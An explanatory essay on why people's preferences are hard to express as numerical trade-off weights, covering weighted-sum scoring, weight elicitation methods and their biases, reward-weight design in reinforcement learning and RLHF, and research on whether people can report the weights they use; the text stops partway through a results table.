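# Why people's preferences are hard to state as numerical weights, and what this does to learning from labelled data

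## What is a trade-off weight, and where does a learning system need one?

Most choices involve trading one good thing for another. Someone looking for a flat wants a low rent and a short commute, but the cheap flats tend to be far away. Decision analysts call rent and commuting time attributes, meaning features that differ between the options and matter to the person choosing. Engineers more often call them "objectives", and civil servants "criteria". A trade-off weight is a number for how much an attribute counts relative to the others when someone scores the options.

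The usual way to score them is a weighted sum. For each attribute, the worst level among the options becomes 0, the best becomes 1, and the rest fall in between in proportion. Then

score = (rent weight × rescaled rent) + (commute weight × rescaled commute) + …

with one term for each attribute and weights that add up to 1. The option with the highest score wins. The UK's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), teaches this sum to officials as the standard form, for decisions as various as environmental priorities and the route of a road.

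### When a weighted sum fits a person's preferences

Some sets of preferences can't be reproduced by any weights. For weights to exist, the person must be able to compare any two options, even if they judge them equally good, and the comparisons must not run in a circle. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate, and hot chocolate to tea. No scores can match these preferences, because tea would have to score both higher and lower than hot chocolate.

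A more demanding condition is independence, which requires that what a person would give up on one attribute to gain on another not depend on the option's other attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, give the example of a meal made up of a main course and a wine. Most gourmets want red with beef and white with fish, so the wine has no score of its own that can be added to a score for the food. Morton's example is a house buyer who values extra floor space for parties, but only if the price leaves money for parties; otherwise the space only adds cleaning. The Government Analysis Function tells readers to listen for a reluctant "it depends" when they ask for a trade-off, since it often means that independence has failed. Analysts can sometimes fix this by choosing better attributes. A buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby, but doesn't need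 both, probably wants somewhere to exercise, which can be a single attribute.

Rescaling in proportion also assumes that each pound and each minute counts the same wherever it falls in the range, which is often false. Morton's house buyer loses 50 points out of 100 when the price goes from £180,000 to £220,000, but only about 30 when it goes from £120,000 to £160,000. A weighted sum can handle this if the analyst replaces the straight line for each attribute with a curve, but much research keeps the straight line. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which concerns people who judge things such as papers under peer review, proves that wrongly assuming linearity can seriously distort the learned preferences, the ranking of candidates and the apparent importance of the criteria.

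### The same person, two sets of weights

Suppose all these conditions hold. The flats on offer have monthly rents from £800 to £1,200 and commutes from 10 to 60 minutes, and our flat-hunter would pay £4 more a month to shorten the commute by one minute. That £4 a minute is an exchange rate, which is how much of one attribute the person would give up for a unit of another.

The weights follow from the exchange rate and the range of each attribute, meaning the distance from its worst level to its best. Going from the longest commute to the shortest saves 50 minutes, which is worth £200 at £4 a minute. Going from the highest rent to the lowest saves £400. The rent range is therefore worth twice the commute range, so the weights are 2/3 for rent and 1/3 for commute.

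One of the flats costs £900 and is 50 minutes away, and another costs £1,050 and is 20 minutes away. The nearer flat saves 30 minutes, worth £120 to this person, but costs £150 more in rent, so the cheaper flat is better by £30. The scores also favour the cheaper flat. It gets 0.75 on rent and 0.2 on commute, for a weighted total of 0.567, while the nearer flat gets 0.375 and 0.8, for 0.517.

The letting agent adds some expensive flats, so the rents now run from £800 to £1,600. The person would still pay £4 a minute. But the rent range is now worth £800, while the commute range is still worth £200, so the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The cheaper flat scores 0.74 and the nearer one 0.71, so the cheaper flat still wins, as it should. With the old weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the scores would be 0.65 and 0.725, and the nearer flat would win, because on the wider rent range those weights amount to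 paying £8 a minute.

The general rule is

pounds per minute = (commute weight ÷ rent weight) × (rent range ÷ commute range)

and it makes trouble for anyone who says that rent and commute "matter equally". Equal weights mean £8 a minute when rents stop at £1,200 and £16 a minute when they go up to £1,600.

| Rents on offer | Rent weight | Commute weight | Implied price of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
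| £800 to £1,200 | 2/3 | 1/3 | £4 |
| £800 to £1,600 | 0.8 | 0.2 | £4 |
| £800 to £1,600 | 2/3 | 1/3 | £8 |
| £800 to £1,200 | 0.5 | 0.5 | £8 |
| £800 to £1,600 | 0.5 | 0.5 | £16 |

A weight has no definite meaning without a range, and the same is true of a bare statement of importance. Morton says that people can answer the question of how important one criterion is relative to another, but that the question is meaningless. An analyst could use an answer to "How much should we pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives?" but not to "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" The Government Analysis Function warns that officials who weight criteria by name tend to give safety a very high weight even when the safest and least safe options hardly differ. Both recommend asking people to compare "swings", where a swing is the improvement from the worst level of a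 criterion to the best. Asked this way, the flat-hunter should give rent a larger weight as the range of rents widens. Experimenters have tested directly whether people make this adjustment.

### Weights that engineers write by hand

A learning system also needs trade-off weights when it has more than one goal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Somebody has to supply the rule that calculates the reward from what happened. For a self-driving car, the rule might add points for progress and subtract points for collisions, jolts and fuel use. The points assigned to each are trade-off weights, even if the engineer doesn't think of them that way.

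In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 publications on self-driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of these, they could work out the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total.

In an invented example, a car earns 100 points for finishing a one-kilometre trip, or 50 if it only gets halfway, and loses 40 for a collision. A crash at the halfway point then scores 10, while staying parked scores 0. If the engineer raises the penalty to 60, the crash scores −10 and staying parked is better. But a car that crashes halfway through ten trips and finishes an eleventh still scores 0 overall, the same as a parked car, even though it has a collision every 600 metres on average.

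Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance, which is an exchange rate between travel and collisions, for nine published reward functions. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver of 16 or 17 would still score higher by driving than by staying off the road. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety isn't the goal. Lenient penalties can also help in training, because a learner that loses too much for each crash may find that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that an engineer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

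I doubt that any engineer would endorse these exchange rates if asked.

All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a linear reward function and then adjusted its weights or attributes until the car drove acceptably. Weights found this way reflect what made the training work, not what trade-offs a passenger or pedestrian would accept. More recently, *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) describes trial and error as widespread and cites evidence that a small change in the weights can drastically change a system's behaviour.

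Hand-written weights are also used to train language models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reviews methods that score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness, completeness and clarity. In the basic version, the reward is again the weighted sum of the answer's scores on the criteria. According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the weights may come from simple category tags, explicit numbers or a learned scheme, and factual correctness must outweigh stylistic clarity. This requirement ranks the two criteria by name, but it fixes an exchange rate between them only once somebody has decided what the lowest and highest scores on each one mean.

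### Datasets that carry a weight vector

An engineer who doesn't know the right weights can put off choosing them. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the rewards for different objectives stay separate and the system learns how to act under many different weightings, so the operator can supply the weights after training. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies this to lorries, with weights on safety, time and energy. With one fixed reward, a dataset only has to support one good policy (a rule for choosing actions). *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies the more demanding problem of supporting a good policy for every possible weighting, which arises because users often state their preferences only after the data are collected.

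One way to teach a system to follow weights is to train it on a weight-labelled dataset, in which each example carries the list of weights, or weight vector, that it is meant to satisfy. An example for the lorry might consist of a traffic situation, the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for safety, time and energy, and a manoeuvre that is best under that vector. If a researcher makes up the vector and computes the manoeuvre from it, the label is right by construction. That is not guaranteed when the vector is supposed to belong to a person. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) follows common usage in calling the weights an individual's "preferences", but a real lorry driver has never seen the vector and would need to know the units and ranges behind it to interpret the 0.3 for time.

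### Comparison labels, and the weights inside them

Most annotators, the people who label data for language models, never encounter a weight. It is hard to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but much easier to pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such judgements, called pairwise comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show annotators several answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number meant to predict what people would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to move the language model towards answers with a high reward, with a penalty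 for straying too far from the starting model.

To get from comparisons to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training finds the rewards that make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and comparisons can never determine their absolute level. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the best known, direct preference optimisation, keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

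Suppose our flat-hunter labels pairs of flats, and a flat's reward is its weighted score times 20. The factor of 20 represents how reliably the person's choices follow the score. The cheaper flat's lead of 0.05 becomes a reward lead of 1, and the person picks it about 73% of the time. If they had cared more about the commute, they would usually have picked the other flat. The weights therefore affect every label although no label contains them, and with enough choices a statistician can try to estimate them. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) mentions a line of research that estimates the weights for users whose objectives are already known.

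With language models, even the attributes are hidden. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest reward model as a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text. One version of Meta's Llama has 4,096 of these features, and none has a name such as "honesty" or "tact". *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used a language model to guess the reasons behind annotators' choices in Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two systems' answers. One guess was a preference for concise answers, which the labels themselves don't record.

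Comparisons are attractive because, as *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it, people can point to the outcome they prefer without compressing everything they care about into a single reward function. But when one answer is more helpful and the other more truthful, the annotator still has to weigh the two qualities in their head. OpenAI's instructions to its annotators, printed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness for most tasks. Annotators were still to choose the more helpful answer if it was "much more helpful", only "slightly less" truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. This rule is an exchange rate expressed in words, and the rate changes with the subject. OpenAI left annotators to use their "best judgment" about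 what counted as "much" or "slightly".

Those instructions applied to the final evaluation of the models. While labelling the training data, the annotators had put helpfulness first. A careful annotator could therefore have followed the instructions at both stages and still given the same pair of answers opposite labels.

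## What happens when people are asked to write the weights down?

The flat-hunter in the last section had a settled exchange rate of £4 a minute, from which the weights could be calculated. Few people have such a rate, so decision analysts have devised several ways to ask people for their weights since the 1970s.

### Five ways of asking

A third attribute makes the methods easier to tell apart. Suppose the flats also vary in size, from 30 to 50 square metres, and that going from the smallest to the largest is worth £100 a month to our flat-hunter. With rents from £800 to £1,200 and commutes from 10 to 60 minutes, going from the worst to the best value is worth £400 a month for rent, £200 for the commute and £100 for size. The correct weights are therefore 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, or about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

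In direct rating, the person rates the importance of each attribute from 0 to 100, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. Ratings of 100, 50 and 25 would produce the correct weights. In point allocation, the person divides exactly 100 points among the attributes, here 57, 29 and 14. *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012) reports that people who do the task twice give more consistent answers with direct rating. Point allocation also makes them keep track of how many points they have left.

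Someone can answer either question without thinking about the ranges. Swing weighting makes the ranges harder to ignore. The analyst describes a flat that is at its worst on every attribute, at £1,200 a month, an hour from work and 30 square metres, and asks which one attribute the person would most like to move to its best level. The flat-hunter picks the rent, so that improvement gets 100 points. The commute comes next, and the flat-hunter decides that improving it deserves 50 points relative to the rent. Size gets 25. In a similar method called SMART (simple multi-attribute rating technique), the person gives the least important attribute 10 points and works upwards, in this case to 20 for the commute and 40 for the rent.

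The trade-off method derives weights from comparisons instead of importance ratings. The analyst describes two flats of the same size. One costs £1,200 and is 10 minutes from work. The other is 60 minutes away, and the person names the rent that would make it equally attractive. Our flat-hunter says £1,000. Cutting the commute from worst to best is therefore worth £200, which is half the full range of rents, so the commute weight is half the rent weight. For a second pair, which trades size against rent, the flat-hunter says £1,100, so the size weight is a quarter of the rent weight. Since the weights must add up to 1, these two answers determine all three.

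If £100 off the rent matters more to a person at some rents than at others, the analyst also needs that person's value curve for rent, which takes more questions to find. For example, the analyst might ask which rent feels halfway in value between £1,200 and £800.

Under the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the person compares every pair of attributes and says which is more important and by how much. They answer in phrases tied to whole numbers from 1 to 9, with 3 for "slightly more important", 5 for "strongly" and 9 for "extremely". A computer then finds the weights that best fit all the ratios (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios). The flat-hunter's correct answers would be 2 for rent over the commute, 4 for rent over size and 2 for the commute over size, but a person is more likely to think in the phrases. Suppose they call rent slightly more important than the commute and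 strongly more important than size, and the commute slightly more important than size. These answers translate to 3, 5 and 3, which are inconsistent, because the two 3s imply that rent is 9 times as important as size, not 5. The best-fitting weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, which amount to paying £3.24 a minute.

Some Finnish researchers have proposed a "balanced" scale, on which "slightly" means 1.5 and "strongly" means 2.33. The same phrases then give weights of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21, and the price of a minute rises to £5.27.

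### Weights that hardly move with the range

When the letting agent added flats at up to £1,600, the rent weight in the two-attribute example should have risen from 2/3 to 0.8. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied ranges in this way in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* to see whether people would adjust their weights. They tested a direct method, in which people state the ratios between weights, and a regression, which estimates the weights from people's judgements. The weights changed less than they should have with both methods, and the shortfall was larger with the direct method.

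Even a partial adjustment leaves a large error. If the flat-hunter moves the rent weight halfway, to 0.73, the weights imply about £5.80 a minute, but the true figure is still £4.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Direct importance ratings didn't change with an attribute's range. Swing and trade-off weights did, but by less than the arithmetic requires. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, added the AHP to the comparison, in a bottom-up version that might have made people more aware of the ranges. The AHP and direct ratios were still significantly less sensitive to the range than swing and trade-off weights.

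According to Riabacke and colleagues, von Nitzsch and Weber explain this by saying that people start from a general sense of how important something like rent usually is, then adjust too little for the options in front of them. That would explain why the swing and trade-off questions work better, since they mention £1,200 and £800 and not just "rent". But Riabacke and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 2012 and concluded that no method had yet made people adjust enough.

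Most of these experiments used students and invented decisions. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, collected 61 published applications to environmental and energy decisions. They couldn't test range sensitivity, since nobody had weighted the same decision over two ranges, but they found some odd weights. In a decision about wind farms, public acceptance differed between the options by one point on a ten-point scale, while investment costs differed by €117 million. One participant gave acceptance seven times the weight of cost. This implies that the participant would have spent over €800 million on one point of acceptance, which may have been true. In another case, participants rated importance directly and gave economic objectives a low weight. Two of them were then surprised when the most expensive option came first.

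### One person, five methods

An early internet experiment shows most clearly what people do with the numbers themselves. For *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) recruited 407 people, mostly students and mainly from Finland and the United States. Each participant named three jobs or careers relevant to their own situation and chose two to five attributes to judge them by, such as salary. They scored the jobs on each attribute, then weighted the attributes using five methods in random order: direct rating, SMART, swing, trade-off and the AHP.

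If the methods measured the same thing, each person's weights would have agreed across them. They roughly agreed for direct rating, swing and trade-off, where people on average gave their most important attribute 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the second. The ratio was 1.5 to 1.8 with SMART, nearly 4 with the AHP on its usual scale, and a little over 2 with the AHP on the balanced scale.

All five methods ranked the same job first for 69% of the participants, but for the other 31% the top job depended on the method. Some of that disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers, which the study couldn't measure because nobody used the same method twice. When participants saw the jobs' final scores without the names of the methods, they were about equally satisfied with all five, so their satisfaction didn't show which method captured their preferences best.

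Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's explanation is that people choose from a small set of convenient numbers. In swing weighting, 62% of people used only multiples of ten, as did 44% in SMART. Almost nobody went above 100 in SMART or below 10 in swing, although the rules allowed both. Someone with two attributes might write 100 and 80, and someone with three might write 100, 80 and 50. The extra attribute raises the ratio between the highest and lowest weights from 1.25 to 2. The SMART data fit this pattern, with an average ratio of 2.8 for people with two attributes and 6.2 for people with five.

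The AHP answers support the same conclusion. Half the participants had the usual scale and half the balanced one, so "strongly more important" meant a ratio of 5 to some people and 2.33 to others. People thinking about the ratio should have chosen the phrase less often when it meant 5. Instead, it made up 22% of the answers on the usual scale and 18% on the balanced one. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, Pöyhönen concludes that people use the numbers to rank attributes, while the analyst's formula treats them as amounts.

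This would also explain part of the insensitivity to range. If rent is already first on the list, it stays first when the range of rents widens, so a person who is only ranking has no reason to change its weight.

Trade-off questions don't prompt people to give round-number ratings of importance, but they had other problems. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked for more trade-offs than they needed so that they could check the answers against each other. Of 373 people, only 36 were perfectly consistent, and all 36 had declared every attribute equally important. Another 35 gave at least one answer that implied a weight of zero. One such answer would be that a job with the best salary and the worst career prospects is no better than a job with the worst of both. Hardly anyone believes that about salary, so these people had probably lost track of what they were being asked.

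### Splitting an attribute in two

Suppose the analyst splits the commute into two attributes, time on the train and time on foot. The flats are the same, but a person who gave rent 100 and the commute 50 may now give rent 100, the train 50 and the walk 40. This raises the commute's share of the total weight from 0.33 to 0.47, and the price of a minute of commuting from £4 to £7.20.

Marttunen and colleagues found five earlier experiments on splitting an attribute into parts, and the weights changed in all five. Experimenters have seen the effect even after telling people to avoid it. In Pöyhönen's thesis, participants gave two broad objectives nearly even average weights, 0.53 and 0.47, when they weighted each as a whole. One objective had two parts and the other had four. When participants weighted the parts instead, the weights of the four parts added up to 0.64.

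The effect of splitting varied a lot between people, however. One participant in the same experiment gave the four-part objective nearly the same weight as a whole (0.77) as in parts (0.79). For some other people, splitting an attribute lowered its weight. An analyst therefore can't correct for splitting by subtracting a fixed amount from every divided attribute.

Many analysts try to avoid the problem by weighting in stages. The person first divides the weight among a few broad objectives, then divides each objective's share among its parts. This creates the opposite error. If seven parts are equally important, and two belong to one objective and five to another, the second objective should get two and a half times the weight of the first. A person looking at only the two objectives may not make that calculation. If they weight the objectives equally, each of the two parts gets 0.25 and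 each of the five gets 0.10.

Marttunen and colleagues looked for this in 103 sets of weights from 23 real decisions with lopsided lists. In 71% of the sets, the average detail weighed more under the shortest heading than under the longest. People may have had good reasons for some of these weights, but a narrower result is harder to explain that way. In 20 sets, the heaviest detail belonged to a heading that wasn't itself the heaviest, and in 17 of those sets that heading was the shortest.

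### Are weights pulled towards equality?

Marttunen and colleagues examined 96 sets of weights on two to four main objectives and found that people rarely weighted the objectives about equally. On average, the lowest weight in a set was 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and the two were within about 20% of each other in only 5% of the sets. Even where the main objectives were the economy, society and the environment, which some writers recommend treating as equals, only 5 of 55 sets came close to equal weights. The researchers had expected more even weights, as one might from people with no clear view. Psychologists have found that people tend towards equal shares when they divide money among investments or probability among possible events, and textbooks on decision analysis warn of a similar "equalising bias" in weights.

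This rules out a widespread habit of writing down equal weights, but people may still shift their weights towards equality. Someone whose true weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 might report 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Those are much closer to equal, yet under Marttunen and colleagues' test they would count as evidence against the bias. An experimenter needs to know the person's true weights to detect the shift.

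Rezaei, a decision researcher at Delft, avoided this problem in 2021 by giving people a task in which the weights had true values to estimate. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) summarise the result in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. With both SMART and swing weighting, people gave the important attributes too little weight and the unimportant ones too much. Estimating a fact isn't the same as reporting a preference, but this is better evidence than the spread of weights in published cases, and it suggests that the weights people state are somewhat more equal than their true weights.

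### Where the trade-off question starts

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the number one started from. In trade-off questions, the starting point is easy to overlook. The flat-hunter works out what rent would make up for a long commute by starting from the highest rent and lowering it until the two flats seem equally good. If they stop too early, at £1,050 when their true answer is £1,000, the commute appears to be worth £150 instead of £200, and its weight comes out too low.

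The analyst could also have found the commute weight by comparing the commute with the least important attribute, asking how short the commute would have to be to match the step from 30 to 50 square metres. The person now starts from 60 minutes and works down. The answer that reflects their preferences is 35 minutes. If they stop early, at 40, they imply that saving 20 minutes is worth as much as the extra space, when it really takes 25. Each minute then looks more valuable than it is, and the commute weight comes out too high. The same tendency to stop early therefore lowers the middle attribute's weight with one set of questions and raises it with the other.

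Sun and colleagues tested this prediction on 336 people in six European countries, who were choosing between imaginary flats. Rents ran from €600 to €1,500, the distance to work from 5 to 15 kilometres, and the distance to the shops from 100 to 500 metres. Everyone answered both kinds of question. Rent was the most important attribute for 85% of them.

| Average weight | Questions built on the most important attribute | Questions built on the least important attribute |
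|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Middle attribute | 0.272 | 0.331 |
| Least important attribute | 0.135 | 0.116 |

The differences were in the direction that anchoring predicts. They were modest on average, but for one person the middle attribute's weight differed by 0.655 between the two sets of questions. A more typical participant, comparing commute and rent directly, judged the full improvement in commute to be worth 42% of the full improvement in rent. When Sun and colleagues calculated the same ratio indirectly, through the shops attribute, it was 50%.

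To find out whether this matters for decisions, they generated sets of five flats at random and ranked them with each person's two sets of weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Five flats make ten pairs, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of about one and a half pairs out of ten on average.

Sun and colleagues recommend asking both kinds of question and computing the weights that best fit all the answers, a procedure known as the best–worst trade-off. They report that it reduces the bias, because most of the resulting weights fell between the two extremes, but a compromise calculated from both sets of answers would be expected to do that. They don't know anyone's true weights, so they can't say whether the compromise is more accurate. The practical benefit is more likely to be that the analyst can see when the two sets of answers disagree.

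### Which method is worth the trouble

The methods differ greatly in what they require of people, especially when there are many attributes. The table shows the answers a perfectly consistent flat-hunter would give and the fewest judgements each method needs in its usual form.

| Method | Flat-hunter's answers | Judgements for 3 attributes | Judgements for 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 100, 50, 25 | 3 | 10 |
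| Point allocation | 57, 29, 14 | 3 | 10 |
| Swing | 100, 50, 25 | 3 | 10 |
| Trade-off | £1,000, £1,100 | 2 | 9 |
| Best–worst trade-off | £1,000, £1,100, 35 minutes | 3 | 17 |
| AHP | 2, 4, 2 | 3 | 45 |

The count makes the trade-off methods look less demanding than they are, because it leaves out the questions about value curves and each judgement is harder than a rating. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants asked for worked examples, especially for the trade-off questions. Sun and colleagues had to discard 68 of 404 completed questionnaires because respondents had named values outside the stated ranges or given the same answer to every question about value curves.

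On this evidence, swing weighting works best for the effort it takes. It responds to the range better than direct rating or the AHP, and it needs no more judgements than direct rating. The trade-off method is preferable when the person is willing to answer extra questions and someone can go through the contradictions with them. The case for the AHP is weak because it needs the most judgements on a long list, responds poorly to the range, and gives weights that depend heavily on the numbers the designer attached to the phrases.

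Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude instead that practitioners can use whichever method they like, so long as they use more than one and look into the differences. But nearly all their questions stated the ranges, which removes much of the advantage that swing has over a bare question about importance. Pöyhönen also reports small, preliminary experiments in which people who had learned how the methods work showed less bias. All these remedies need time and usually an analyst. Marttunen and colleagues say that a large environmental case with 10 to 15 participants can easily take 6 to 18 months.

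### Specialists who tune reward weights

The engineers who set reward weights for self-driving cars by trial and error used none of these methods. But they had advantages over a student filling in a questionnaire, since they understood the formula and could see what their weights led to.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023) gave reinforcement learning practitioners a problem that looks easy. A creature lives on a grid of 16 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for it to spend as little time hungry as possible. The practitioners had to decide how much reward to give for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. If being free of thirst earns too much, the creature may earn the most reward by staying beside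 the water and starving. Two later papers report that the practitioners found even these four weights surprisingly difficult to set.

Both later papers test a remedy, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It starts from an expert's rankings of some example behaviours and measures how far a reward function ranks them in the same order. When there are no ties, the coefficient is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

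so it runs from −1 to 1. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, illustrate it with a car. A safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 50. A driver who crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks this driver above a parked car. A sensible person would put the parked car higher. The other five of the six possible pairs agree, and the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

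They then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry creature. The functions were ones people had written for Booth and colleagues, or rescaled versions of those. The practitioners had seen a ranking of 12 example behaviours and had to pick the function that fitted the ranking better. When they could see only the functions, they picked the one that trained the better creature 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half of them did no better than guessing. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result. When they could also see the coefficient for each function, the figure rose to 93%. Three of the 11 made no mistakes even without the coefficient, so some people can do this, but a degree or a job in the field doesn't guarantee it.

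Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In a second study, Muslimani, Du and colleagues had 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates set the weights themselves (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026). The task was a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags on the moon. The reward is a weighted sum of eight features, and the weights in the simulation's own reward function differ greatly in size, so equal weights don't work.

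One of the researchers acted as the expert, watching pairs of video clips and choosing the better landing in each. The practitioners saw 15 of these pairs with the expert's choices. After every change to the weights, they could see the total reward each clip would receive and check whether their weights agreed with the expert. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient, which summarized the 15 comparisons in one number. When the practitioners were satisfied, the researchers trained spacecraft on their final weights and counted how often each one landed on the pad.

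The average success rate was 0.20 for the five people without the coefficient and 0.63 for the six who had it, with very large standard errors of 0.20 and 0.18. Five success rates that average 0.20 can have a standard error of 0.20 only if one is close to 1 and the other four are close to 0. So one unaided practitioner apparently found weights that worked almost perfectly, while the other four found weights that hardly ever produced a landing. In the group with the coefficient, at least one person must also have had a success rate of about 0.2 or less. The difference between the groups is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test, which considers only whether the coefficient helps. The result would look quite different if one more unaided person had succeeded.

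It is therefore too early to say how much the coefficient helps. The failures in the unaided group are more informative, because these practitioners didn't have to work out their own preferences. They were given the preferences, with examples, and could check their weights against each example, but they still couldn't find eight weights that worked. The study was harder than normal practice in one respect, because nobody could train a spacecraft and watch it fly before settling on the weights.

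The unaided practitioners adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and those with the coefficient 44 times, so the problem was not a lack of effort. Muslimani and colleagues took this as a reason to stop asking people for weights, and instead trained reward models directly on the expert's choices between clips.

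## Do people know which weights they use?

If people's stated weights change with the method of asking, one possible reason is that they don't know what drives their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the best-known argument for this view, holds that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, they work out what would plausibly have caused the choice and report that. This feels to them like looking inward, but an outsider could have made the same guess.

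### Stockings and spilled coffee

In one of their studies, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking silly. But the denials fit with later experiments in which people failed to notice that someone had secretly swapped their choice.

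Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, who had people read a file on a woman applying for a counselling job. Some versions mentioned that she was attractive, had excellent grades, had been in a car accident or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and some readers expected to meet her. The readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, then said how much each of the five factors had affected each judgement. People who had not seen the file guessed how such factors would affect their own judgements.

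For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' reports were close to useless, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories, which happen to be right about intelligence.

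*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that agreement with outsiders can't show where the readers' answers came from, because readers who really could look inward would also agree with outsiders whose theory was correct. The experiment is also weak because each reader saw only one version of the file. The correlations therefore compare group averages over just five factors, and nobody could check a reader's report against that reader's own judgements.

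Nisbett and Wilson knew of some evidence that people can report their weights. When other researchers asked stockbrokers and clinical psychologists for the weights they used, almost all the studies found at least some match with the weights fitted to their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since a stockbroker who has learned how much earnings should matter can repeat the rule. To test this, they suggested asking people for their weights before they make the judgements, or asking what weights a colleague would use. If those answers were as accurate as the weights people reported afterwards, the reports wouldn't be evidence of introspection.

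According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson accepted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

### A hundred choices, then a report

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three of the studies, 723 people each made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes, or plot and dialogue for films. The researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but did not tell them they would have to report it.

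Earlier researchers had usually assumed that everyone uses a weighted sum. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might go by a single attribute, count several attributes equally and ignore the rest, or notice only which option is better on each attribute and not by how much. Some of these can be combined, giving six possible methods including the full weighted sum. For each person, they estimated how probable each method was and which weights best explained the 100 choices under it. The person's fitted weights were an average over the six methods, with more probable methods counting for more. Only 40% of people used the full weighted sum.

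After making their choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale that ended at "It completely determined my choices". They also ticked the attributes they had considered and picked the one they had used most. Morris and colleagues combined each person's answers into nine reported weights and calculated how well these correlated with the person's nine fitted weights.

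| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
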